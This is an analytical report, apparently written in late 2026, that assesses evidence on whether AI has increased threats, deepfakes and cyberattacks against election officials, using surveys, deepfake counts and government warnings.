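Six points is about 2.8 times that. If nothing had changed, random sampling would produce a gap at least this large about once in 180 tries.

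This calculation assumes that the 3-point margins are accurate. Even a perfectly random sample of 834 people from a list of 8,760 would have a margin of about 3.2 points, and weighting usually makes it larger. If the true margins were above 4.2 points, the fall would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The word "ever" makes the fall harder to interpret. An official who received a threat in 2021 should still report it in 2026, so within a fixed group of people the share can't fall, even in a year without new threats. The fall must come from changes in who holds these jobs, who answers the survey, or what people remember and count as harassment.

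Turnover could explain some of the drop, because officials who have been harassed may leave and their replacements may not have been harassed yet. In EVIC's 2024 survey, 14% of officials, and 27% of those in the largest jurisdictions, had considered leaving because of fear for their safety, threats or intimidation. About 8% had worked in elections for only a year, which suggests that newcomers replaced roughly 6% of officials in the nine months between the Brennan Center's last two surveys. That could lower the share who had experienced threats, harassment or abuse from 38% to 32% only if every official who left had experienced them and none of the newcomers had, so turnover is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

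It is also hard to say how many people harassment has driven out. In 2024 the Brennan Center and EVIC asked officials, in the same words, whether they personally knew anyone who had left election work at least partly because of such fears. The Brennan Center found that 33% did, and EVIC found that 48% did. But EVIC's percentage leaves out about 150 respondents for whom it recorded no answer. If none of them knew anyone who had left, the figure would be 37%.

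With such low response rates, a change in who answered could produce the whole fall without any change in harassment. Suppose 32% of all officials had experienced threats, harassment or abuse in both years. If 12% of them answered the 2025 survey, compared with 9.2% of other officials, the overall response rate would be the actual 10.1% and the survey would show 38%. If both groups were equally likely to answer in 2026, that survey would show 32%. The margin of error does not account for this kind of error. The Brennan Center's *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* had response rates of 5% to 7% and described them as typical for national surveys of local officeholders.

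The share of officials who had received a threat had already fallen by six points once before, from 17% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. That fall is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is even less likely than the 2026 fall to be due to chance. Past threats cannot disappear, so the earlier fall must largely reflect different respondents or different questioning, and the same could be true of the fall in 2026.

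These changes are weak evidence either for blaming AI or for dismissing the danger. The combined share rose while chatbots were spreading, then fell while they were still improving. Politics also changed over these years, and the 2025 survey followed a presidential election, while the 2026 survey came nine months before the midterms. The best baseline is the 17% of officials who reported threats in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. The 2026 figure was 14%, so the Brennan Center's series shows no increase from that baseline, though the three-point drop could be chance.

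EVIC's surveys had similar results. EVIC collected responses for its *2022 Local Election Official Survey Codebook* (2022) between June and September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. One in four officials had received violent threats after the 2020 election, as had nearly two thirds of those in large cities, according to InvestigateWest's *A quarter of local election officials received violent threats after 2020 election*. The 2024 figures, 29% overall and 67% in the largest jurisdictions, are only slightly higher, and the questions may have been worded differently.

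### How the threats arrived

In 2026, 65% of the officials who had received threats had received at least one in person, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). The table shows how officials said threats reached them in earlier years. They could choose more than one answer.

| Route | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, corrected |
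|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Over the phone | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Social media | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Email | – | – | 33% |
| Mail | 25% | 26% | 24% |

AI hardly makes it easier to threaten someone in person, because the person making the threat still has to travel and risk arrest. AI could help find an official's home address, but few of these threats happened at homes. In *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026), the Committee for Safe and Secure Elections (CSSE), a group of election officials and police, reports that 74% of respondents threatened in person were threatened at election offices, 35% at polling places and 6% at homes. Only about 76 respondents had been threatened in person, so 6% is roughly five people.

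If 65% of threatened officials had received a threat in person, the other 35%, or about 5% of all officials, had received threats only from a distance. AI could have written some of those threats or read them aloud, but a one-line threat takes almost no time to write without it. Some of the threats probably also predate ChatGPT, since the survey didn't limit when they were received.

The growing share of in-person threats doesn't show that remote threats are becoming rarer. Only about 100 people a year answer this question, so the rise from 53% to 65% could be due to chance. The Brennan Center's results also don't list email separately until 2024. In 2023, 13% of respondents chose "other", which may include officials threatened by email. The results therefore provide no baseline from before 2024 for email, the route by which AI could most easily produce many different threats.

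### Concern about AI

In the 2026 survey, 63% of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74% had the same concern about false information online. These figures measure concern, which officials can have without ever having faced an attack. The AI question also covers very different worries, since a clerk who expects more records requests and one who expects a call in a cloned voice would both answer yes.

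Officials were worried about false information before chatbots could write it. In early 2022, 64% said false information about elections had already made their job more dangerous. In 2025, 81% were concerned about false information spreading on social media. The 2026 figure was 74%, but that year's question asked about effects on officials' work, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern has fallen. The center's 2024 and 2025 results contain no comparable question about AI, so it is unclear whether concern about AI has grown.

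Officials' fears do not closely follow the record of attacks. In early 2024, only 21% were concerned about swatting, though someone had swatted a secretary of state that January. In 2026, most were concerned about AI, though there was still no publicly confirmed case of a cloned voice on a call to an election office. The AI question was worded much more broadly, which explains part of the gap. Officials may also be right to worry about an attack that has not happened yet, especially when the tools are improving quickly.

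The share of local election officials who use AI at work was 5% in 2024, 8% in 2025 and 16% in 2026. They mostly used it for tasks such as drafting social media posts. Almost half of officials (46%) wanted government guidance on using AI in election administration. Because most have little experience of using AI at work, many may base their view of the risk on news reports and training exercises. Their concern may still be justified, but this is another reason not to treat it as a measure of attacks.

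Gronke and colleagues found that 30% of officials had reduced their contact with the public in response to threats and harassment, and 42% had changed policies or procedures. If fear of cloned voices made clerks stop answering calls from unknown numbers, voters would find it harder to get help even if no impostor ever called.

According to Government Technology's *Phishing, Disinformation Top 2024 Election Security Concerns*, the Center for Digital Government polled city, county and state employees for the security company Arctic Wolf. The threats they most expected in the 2024 election were disinformation and phishing. Both were already common, so the poll is weak evidence of whether AI had made them cheaper or more frequent.

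### Has anyone asked about AI-enabled attacks?

Neither the Brennan Center nor EVIC has published results on how many officials have experienced an attack that used AI. The closest question, in EVIC's 2024 survey, was when officials had last experienced "malicious impersonation". About 96% said never, about 2.5% said within the past year, and 1.6% said longer ago. In jurisdictions with more than 100,000 voters, 13% said they had experienced it at some point.

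The 2.5% and 1.6% don't show a rise, because they represent only about 16 and 11 people, and officials gave only their most recent incident, so anyone who had experienced impersonation in both periods counts only in the later one. EVIC also didn't ask how the impostor had done it, so a fake Facebook account in a clerk's name and a call in a cloned voice would both count. Still, the question covers a limited period, so EVIC could repeat it to see whether impersonation has become more common since 2024.

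EVIC's *2025 LEO Survey* included questions on technology, cybersecurity and AI, but its listed topics do not include threats and harassment. EVIC says the AI questions cover AI's effect on operations and offices' AI policies, and it lists the results as forthcoming. It also planned a short survey for spring 2026 and a full one for the summer, either of which could have included questions about attacks.

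*Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (2026) is a smaller study that looked more closely at officials' digital safety, through interviews with election workers and an online survey of 45 officials. The officials interviewed had experienced hacking, doxing and false claims about them online. They were less prepared to protect their personal devices and accounts than their office systems. One pointed out that anyone could get officials' contact information through a records request. A survey that asks only about attacks on the office would miss a phishing email sent to a clerk's private account.

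Surveys outside the United States have the same gap. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, surveyed 229 electoral officials in 73 countries for *Challenges for electoral officials in the information environment around elections*. Most had faced disinformation or online aggression while in their posts. However, the question did not mention AI, and the survey began in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released. With about three respondents per country, the survey also can't show where the problem is worst.

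In Britain, the Local Government Information Unit, a think tank, surveyed 259 electoral administrators about the 2024 general election. Sixty percent had been abused at a polling station or seen a team member abused there, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Electoral staff facing “intolerable” conditions with more than half reporting abuse* (2025). The figure isn't comparable with the American ones because it includes people who only witnessed abuse. It also concerns abuse at polling stations, where AI makes little difference.

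### A question that could measure AI attacks

Asking officials whether they have received an AI-written phishing email would not work, because they can seldom tell what software a sender used. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* also warns that such emails could be harder to recognise as scams.

When officials have to guess whether AI wrote a phishing email, their guesses can badly distort survey results. Suppose, hypothetically, that each official judges one phishing email and that AI wrote 20% of the emails. If officials recognise 30% of the AI-written emails and wrongly attribute 15% of the human-written ones to AI, 18% of officials would report an AI attack. If the true share of AI-written emails doubled to 40%, the reported share would rise only to 21%, a change that a survey with a 3-point margin of error could easily miss.

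Researchers could try to correct for this by testing officials on sample emails to measure both error rates:

true share = (reported share − false alarms) / (share recognised − false alarms)

In the example, this is (18 − 15) / (30 − 15), or 20%, which is correct. But the division also magnifies a 3-point margin of error to 20 points, so the estimate would range from 0% to 40%.

It would be better to ask officials what happened and then, separately, what evidence they have that AI was involved. For example:

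1. In the past 12 months, how many times did you or your staff receive each of the following, at work or on a personal account?
   - a message from someone posing as a colleague, vendor or official that included details about your office
   - a call or voice message that imitated the voice of someone you know
   - a fake image, recording or video of you, your staff or your office
   - a threat by phone, email, text or social media
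2. For each kind, did anyone click a link, share information or follow a false instruction? About how many hours did staff spend dealing with it?
3. What evidence do you have that the sender used AI: a confession, a finding by police or a technical expert, your own impression, or none?

The first question could show whether attacks had become more common, and the second how much they cost the office. Officials could answer both without having to recognise AI-written text. Researchers could use answers to the third to set a minimum number of AI attacks, if they counted only confessions and expert findings. None of the three questions would show what the attacker paid.

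The Brennan Center's current sample would be large enough to detect a big change. If 2.5% of officials reported a call in an imitated voice one year and 5% the next, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors before adjusting for weighting. Researchers could also contact officials who had left since the previous survey to find out whether those who faced the most attacks were missing from the results.

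## Counts of AI use in elections across countries

Several research groups and governments have counted uses of AI in elections around the world, but no published survey gives a figure for AI attacks on election officials. The counts come mainly from news stories and social media, so they mostly cover uses the public could see.

### What researchers counted in 2024

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election of July 2024, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined (IET, 2024). The European Commission's memo *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) recorded no major operation capable of disrupting the European Parliament elections.

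Most of the British cases came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to *AI disinformation* (2024), an article in The Strategist by the institute's researchers. The fakes included videos of candidates saying things they had never said. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories. The articles cost almost nothing to write, but many still contained the instructions to the chatbot and attracted little attention.

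The institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the US presidential campaign, but still called the amount moderate. Some of it was about candidates for local office, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary of the institute's research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, searched media reports for any political use of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. Media reports portrayed 69% of the incidents as harmful.

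People who cite the 215 incidents sometimes overlook those 67. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation, but also says that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database that WIRED magazine compiled during 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a candidate in California who had laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 attempts at political deception.

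### Canada's official count

Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's signals intelligence agency, counted only hostile uses of AI. Its *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) found 102 reported cases in 2023 and 2024, affecting 41 of 151 elections, or 27%. The previous edition found one case between 2021 and 2023.

The 102 cases consist of 60 campaigns that spread AI-made disinformation, 36 networks of automated social media accounts, and sexual deepfakes of politicians in six elections. (The report's summary gives 34 networks, but the total is 102 only if there are 36.) The number of disinformation campaigns rose from seven in 2023 to 53 in 2024. The share of elections with at least one such campaign grew much less, from 14% to 27%, partly because 2024 had more elections and some countries faced several campaigns.

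An earlier Canadian assessment, in a document published by the Foreign Interference Commission, found online disinformation in all 146 national elections held between July 2021 and spring 2023. The increase therefore does not mean that disinformation spread to elections that would otherwise have had none, though AI could add to the amount of disinformation or change how people made it.

Communications Security Establishment Canada (2025) said in a news release that "hostile foreign actors" had used AI to target 27% of elections. The agency's report does not support that, because the agency could not attribute 49% of the activity to anyone and attributed another 17% to people inside the country holding the election. Russia or groups aligned with it accounted for 19%, and China or its allies for 11%.

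AMCTO's *New Report on Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Processes* passed on the count of 102 cases to Ontario's municipal clerks, who were preparing for local elections in 2026. Those cases involve disinformation and the harassment of politicians, so clerks can learn little from them about what attacks to expect by email.

### Why the totals cannot be added or ranked

The table shows how much the definitions vary.

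| Who counted | What counts as one case | Elections covered | Includes uses not meant to deceive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | A fake that went viral | UK, 2024 | Some satire | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | A fake that went viral | France and EU, 2024 | Not stated | 11 |
| IPIE | An incident in media reports | 50 countries, 2024 | Yes | 215 |
| WIRED, reviewed by Kapoor and Narayanan | A known use, counted in each country affected | Worldwide, 2024 | Yes | 78 |
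| Communications Security Establishment Canada | A campaign, network or harassment case | 151 elections, 2023–2024 | No | 102 |

Adding these numbers would count well-known cases several times. The Biden robocall, for example, is in WIRED's database and would also meet IPIE's definition. WIRED's own rules can also produce duplicates. Its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* gives each country its own entry if a group uses AI-made advertisements to target several countries during the EU elections.

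The percentages are also hard to compare. The Turing Institute found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections (17%) between January 2023 and May 2024, according to TechInformed. Canada's figure is 27% and IPIE's is 80%. The periods overlap and IPIE also counted harmless uses, so the three figures don't establish a steep rise. Canada's 151 elections include the European Parliament election 27 times, once for each member state. Counting it once would reduce the total to 125.

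Ranking countries has similar problems. IPIE found 30 incidents each in India and the United States, though India has about four times as many people. It found very few in 11 countries, including Finland, Mozambique and Panama, and only one in some of these. CIVICUS lists possible reasons for the low counts that are unrelated to attackers, including less press coverage and fewer people online.

Counts of AI use can depend more on the unit counted than on what happened in an election. South Korean authorities found 388 illegal deepfake items online during the 2024 general election, more than the total number of incidents IPIE found in all 50 countries. The authorities counted individual videos and images, while IPIE could count hundreds of copies of one video as a single incident.

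### How many cases targeted election administrators?

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of these counts that separates election administrators from candidates and voters. IPIE's database records who used AI and how, according to a 2025 IPIE press release. WIRED's tracker lets readers filter cases by features such as country, platform or format (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Beyond disinformation and deepfakes*, 2024).

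The most systematic academic coding so far, *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), has the same limitation. It combines two trackers, maps the places, actors, platforms and formats involved, and sorts the uses into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, "impostering" and spoofing. A fake election official could fall under several of these, but the labels describe what the maker was doing rather than who had to deal with it. The number of attacks on election administrators in these datasets is therefore unknown.

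To count attacks on local election officials, a useful dataset would record who was imitated, who was supposed to believe the fake, and who had to respond. A single "target" column would not be enough. For example, a fake recording in which a county clerk announces that a polling place has closed imitates the clerk, deceives voters, and leaves the clerk's office to answer the calls. Many American clerks also run for election, so a coder could file an attack on one under "candidate". IPIE's database is open to anyone, and at ten minutes per incident, one person could recode all 215 incidents in about 36 hours.

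A few cases from abroad come close to attacks on election officials. The Ada Lovelace Institute searched for news of AI use in six countries that voted in the first half of 2024. In Bangladesh, it found a deepfake of Dhaka's police chief calling for an election boycott, and two others on election night that falsely announced candidates' withdrawal. In Pakistan, deepfakes showed prominent members of a political party calling for a boycott. In October 2025, according to the training company AI CERTs, a fake news broadcast in Ireland claimed that the presidential election was cancelled. The fake imitated a broadcaster rather than an election office, though a voter who believed it might well have called an election office to check.

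The Canadian report describes a tactic that could easily be used against local election offices. A state-aligned Russian network that researchers call Storm-1679 tried to overwhelm news organisations, researchers and fact-checkers by using generative AI to send them large numbers of requests to verify stories. Election offices would find this tactic harder to ignore than newspapers do, because the law requires them to answer records requests. This is the clearest known case of someone deliberately using AI to exhaust an organisation's staff during elections.

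No one has shown that the best-known recent attack on an election authority outside the United States used AI. Hackers affiliated with the Chinese state broke into Britain's Electoral Commission and had access to emails and to the names and addresses of people registered to vote between 2014 and 2021. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, which Stockwell gave to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, mentions fake recordings of election officials only as a risk for future elections.

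Older campaigns against election authorities also did great damage without AI. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* describes years of coordinated attacks on Brazil's electoral system before the failed coup that followed the 2022 election, and days of protests in Peru over baseless doubts about the 2021 results. International IDEA's *Safeguarding Democracy*, a study of seven countries that voted in 2024, including Mexico, found that false stories were often about how the election was run. Generative AI had not yet made a serious difference in those countries. Because election administrators were clearly a common subject of disinformation, the lack of data on who was targeted matters more.

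### Fakes were already cheap

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of producing each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars. One video in WIRED's database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

They argue that AI does little to change misinformation because reaching people has always been harder than making false content, and people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe. In their view, additional fakes just compete for the same audience.

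People make "cheap fakes" with ordinary editing or by putting a real picture in a false context. In the 2024 US election, the News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI-made content. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reports that 6% of the roughly 1,000 election falsehoods in the project's catalogue involved generative AI. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. In India, someone made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi seem to predict his rival's victory by cutting the word "not" from a speech, which takes a few minutes with any video editor.

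These shares show that the old methods still work, but they don't measure how much AI saved the people who used it. The saving could be larger for attacks on local offices than Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates suggest, because their cases were mostly fakes meant for a large audience, which a forger pays a few hundred dollars to make once. Without AI, a forger who wanted a different video for each of the 3,007 US counties, with the right ballots and building in each, would pay about $900,000 at $300 a video. AI could remove most of that cost, apart from the research on each county.

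The point about audiences is also less reassuring for clerks than for candidates. A fake video of ballot stuffing may not change the vote of someone who already believes the local office is cheating, but it may lead that person to phone the office, demand records or send a threat. Someone who wants to make trouble for a clerk therefore only needs to stir up people who are already suspicious. Stockwell adds that fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch local contests, so a false claim there could last longer.

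*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that production costs, quality or distribution explain how people use deepfakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because secretly smearing an opponent could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. If so, cheaper tools alone would not lead many of them to start making hidden fakes. An anonymous person with a grudge against a county clerk has less to lose, so this restraint probably protects candidates better than it protects election offices.

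Researchers on both sides of this argument say AI speeds up existing efforts. *This may be the most detailed work so far* (2024) summarizes a Center for Media Engagement finding that many American uses of AI in 2024 grew out of strategies from earlier elections. The legal scholar Nate Persily similarly said in the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024) that AI helps good and bad actors alike pursue the goals they have always had.

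### South Korea's 27-fold rise

South Korea has some of the most detailed official figures. The number of illegal deepfake items rose from 388 in 2024 to 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to the newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun), which cited the interior ministry.

Part of the rise surely reflects better monitoring. Over 19 days in early 2024, the National Election Commission found 129 illegal posts with a system so limited that it probably missed many more, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes proliferate across Asia during busy election year*. The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel* reported that the commission assigned a large workforce to the search before the 2025 vote. For the June 2026 local elections, it had a 440-member team for false information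 and defamation, and new detection software, according to Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*.

If monitoring had, hypothetically, found one in ten illegal items in 2024 and every one in 2025, the true increase would be from 3,880 to 10,510, less than threefold. Nobody has published the real detection rates. The law also restricts deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, so some items may be campaign videos that would be legal in other countries.

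The 2026 figures do not show another jump. By late May, days before the vote, the commission had made 10,319 requests to delete deepfakes (The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*). This count was close to the total for the presidential election and likely to pass it, but local elections have far more candidates to imitate.

Police figures did keep rising. Police investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the 2026 local elections and referred 26 of them to prosecutors, up from 26 investigated and three referred in 2025, according to 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. But police effort changed again too, as they handled all election crimes themselves for the first time. They investigated 8,192 people in total, twice as many as in the previous local elections, and about 1% of them were deepfake suspects. The number investigated for election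 violence rose from 84 to 327, and AI is unlikely to explain that increase.

Deepfakes are also a small part of illegal election material online. The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that authorities found 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds in four elections from 2022 to 2025. The deepfakes from 2024 and 2025 would make up about 4% of those posts.

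In 2025, the commission planned to focus on fake videos of the main presidential candidates. The videos described in *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* (Choi, 2025) ridiculed or discredited leading politicians. Because a team monitoring for fakes of candidates will mostly find those, these figures are weak evidence about whether anyone imitated the commission's own staff.

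### Counts for 2025 and 2026

There are fewer academic counts after 2024. The Turing Institute followed AI in that year's elections, and *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes how people used it for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation, as well as covering attempts to corrupt the information that chatbots draw on. Its summary gives no total to compare with the 16 and 11. CIVICUS found no comprehensive data on election deepfakes in 2025 and noted that news coverage had declined. Any count based on news reports would have fallen even if the number of deepfakes had stayed the same.

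The broadest figure for 2026 comes from the security company Surfshark, which has counted election deepfakes back to January 2020. It found 27% more reported cases in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to 김 (2026), in *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가…한국, 누적 사례 세계 3위*. The monthly average rose by about 69%.

The increase may well be real, because the tools have improved and people probably aren't using them less. But Surfshark sells protection against online threats, and its count depends on which countries vote in a given year. South Korea, which has the third-highest number of cases since 2020, held elections in both years. The count stops in September, so it leaves out the final weeks before the US midterms. A rise in deepfakes of politicians would not necessarily bring a rise in attacks on election offices.

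### What the public counts miss

All these counts include public fakes far more readily than phishing emails or private calls. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged that its method was unlikely to uncover AI use hidden from the public, because journalists favour uses that the public can see. It reviewed 100 search results per country and searched mainly in English, so it could easily have missed a local report about an election office.

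Suppose a tracker finds 90% of viral deepfakes of election officials but only 1% of private calls in cloned voices. If it finds no deepfakes, there was almost certainly at most one, since it would miss two only 1% of the time. But it could find no calls even if there were hundreds, since it would have a 5% chance of missing all of them if there were 298.

The low totals for 2024 are therefore fairly good evidence that viral AI fakes about election offices were rare, at least in countries with an active press. They are nearly useless as evidence about phishing and private calls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that AI's role in the 2024 elections was exaggerated, which is reasonable for public disinformation. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities around the world, warns against becoming less vigilant because of the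 early evidence. That warning is more persuasive for private attacks, which hardly anyone has looked for.

Canada's agency was better placed to find such cases because it used classified as well as public sources. It recorded three phishing campaigns against political and government organisations in 2023 and 2024, but could not tell whether any of them involved AI. It had not seen anyone use generative AI to trick election authorities into giving up information or access, but said this might already have happened.

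Criminals had by then shown that the method works on other organisations. In 2024 they used a deepfake of a chief financial officer on a video call to get an employee in Hong Kong to transfer nearly C$35 million. That case became public because the money was missing, but a clerk who gave an impostor a password might not notice any loss.

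## Assessments by governments and AI companies

Canada's count of 102 cases is unusual for an intelligence agency because readers can at least check the count. Most official statements about AI and cyberattacks are assessments, in which analysts weigh whatever evidence they have, some of it secret, and usually publish only their conclusions. Readers then have to decide how far to trust the analysts.

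The forecast to 2028 in NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Classified intelligence can be very good evidence, because a spy agency that reads an attacker's messages may learn that AI wrote the phishing emails, something the office that received them can't learn. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular sentence is based on an intercepted message or a company's blog post.

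### What the wording means

British government analysts use a fixed scale on which "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. On the American intelligence scale, "likely" means 55% to 80%. In January 2024, CISA wrote that generative AI would "likely" bring no new risks. If it meant the word in the American intelligence sense, it put the chance of new risks at 20% to 45%.

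Analysts also state how confident they are, based on the quality of their evidence. *2024 Election Threat Landscape*, by EI-ISAC and others, expresses "high confidence" that politically motivated hackers were "highly likely" to step up their efforts against the election, but only "moderate confidence" that criminals would sell more election data online. An election office cannot tell from these ratings how many attacks to expect, and assessments seldom include prices.

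The FBI's annual cybercrime figures for 2025 were the first to cover AI-assisted fraud. Investment scams cost victims US$8.6 billion, and the FBI confirmed the use of AI in $632 million of that, or about 7%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The share could be low because most victims can't recognise AI, as the article concluded, or because most scammers didn't use it. The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. The figures measure victims' losses, so they don't show what attackers spent, and they would miss an attack in which a clerk gave away a password but lost no money.

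In September 2026 Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, described "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by attackers, CyberScoop reported. CyberScoop cited the new section of the FBI's figures as evidence of a measurable impact. That section covers a single year, so it can't show growth, though Bilnoski may have had unpublished evidence.

### The American judgment of September 2024

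Experts had warned that 2024 would be the "first AI election" (The Fulcrum, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). Six weeks before the vote, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. They judged that generative AI was improving and accelerating parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. The agencies had seen Russia, Iran and China use it, and Russia had produced the most AI content about the election.

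The first half of that judgment describes an observed speed-up. The second half is harder to test because people can disagree about what would count as a revolution.

The agencies also said the risk depended on whether foreign operatives could get around the restrictions in many AI tools without being noticed, or develop sophisticated models of their own, and whether they could then get their material to the right audience. By late 2026, open-weight models had made the restrictions less of an obstacle. Reaching an audience was still difficult, though much less so for someone attacking an election office.

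The judgment was about propaganda aimed at voters, so it is weak evidence about phishing emails or cloned voices aimed at county clerks. The agencies may have known more about those attacks than they published.

### Britain's forecasts and the rise in autumn 2026

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques. In May 2025 it forecast that attacks would become more frequent and intense by 2027, but thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then.

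The forecasts of more attacks included no estimate of the increase, so almost any rise would fit them. The NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, but it doesn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but that by September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, still expected AI-enabled attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet give AI as much freedom as attackers can.

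Martin reported that, as late as 3 November, experts had not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be true if attackers switched to AI without attacking much more often, or if investigators needed several weeks to recognise AI in the September incidents. A count of all attacks, with and without AI, would help show which explanation is right.

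The NCSC's November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, also explained why attacks had become cheaper. Attackers were using frameworks originally built to test an organisation's defences, in which AI agents do much of the hacking. According to Martin, they combined these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to AI companies' models. A ready-made framework lowers the set-up cost, and a cheap model lowers the marginal cost. The agents also search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts, which could raise the chance of success. The agency gave no figure for any of these changes.

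The agency added that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now, though that is little help to a small office where nobody monitors the network. It also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The 2025 forecast about fully automated attacks had only just held up by early December 2026. In the campaigns investigators had documented, AI agents carried out most of the steps, but people still chose the targets and supervised. NCSC's latest annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), states that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

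### Warnings from the FBI and CISA

Much of the American alarm in late 2026 concerned ARTEX, a free framework released in July. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The software-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after GitHub removed the framework. Some of these panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

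The earlier estimate of $171 for a break-in done entirely with AI left out set-up work. Free frameworks spare attackers much of that work, which makes the estimate more realistic.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November and widened it to the whole class of tools on 5 December, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). In December, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It called ARTEX one example of a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. That shift is the FBI's interpretation of the campaigns it observed, and it published no count to show how broad the shift is.

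The notice includes evidence that others can check. The FBI listed 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks and said that the word "artex" may appear in file names or in the labels that software sends to a server. Network logs can therefore sometimes show that an attacker used AI, which the text of a phishing email seldom can. But attackers can change the label to a harmless one such as "security-scan", and offices that keep no logs cannot make these checks.

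The NCSC and the FBI appear to disagree about what these tools add. The NCSC said they give the typical attacker no new capability. The FBI said ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Both can be right, because the NCSC was describing people who already attack networks and can work faster with AI, while the FBI was also describing potential new attackers. Neither agency has published how many unskilled people have used the tools.

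Greig reported that companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, which is the nearest available figure to a measured increase. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the extra breaches would make up 23% to 50% of the new total. That range does not estimate how many attacks used AI, because AI could also have replaced older methods in the other breaches.

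### Were election offices among the victims?

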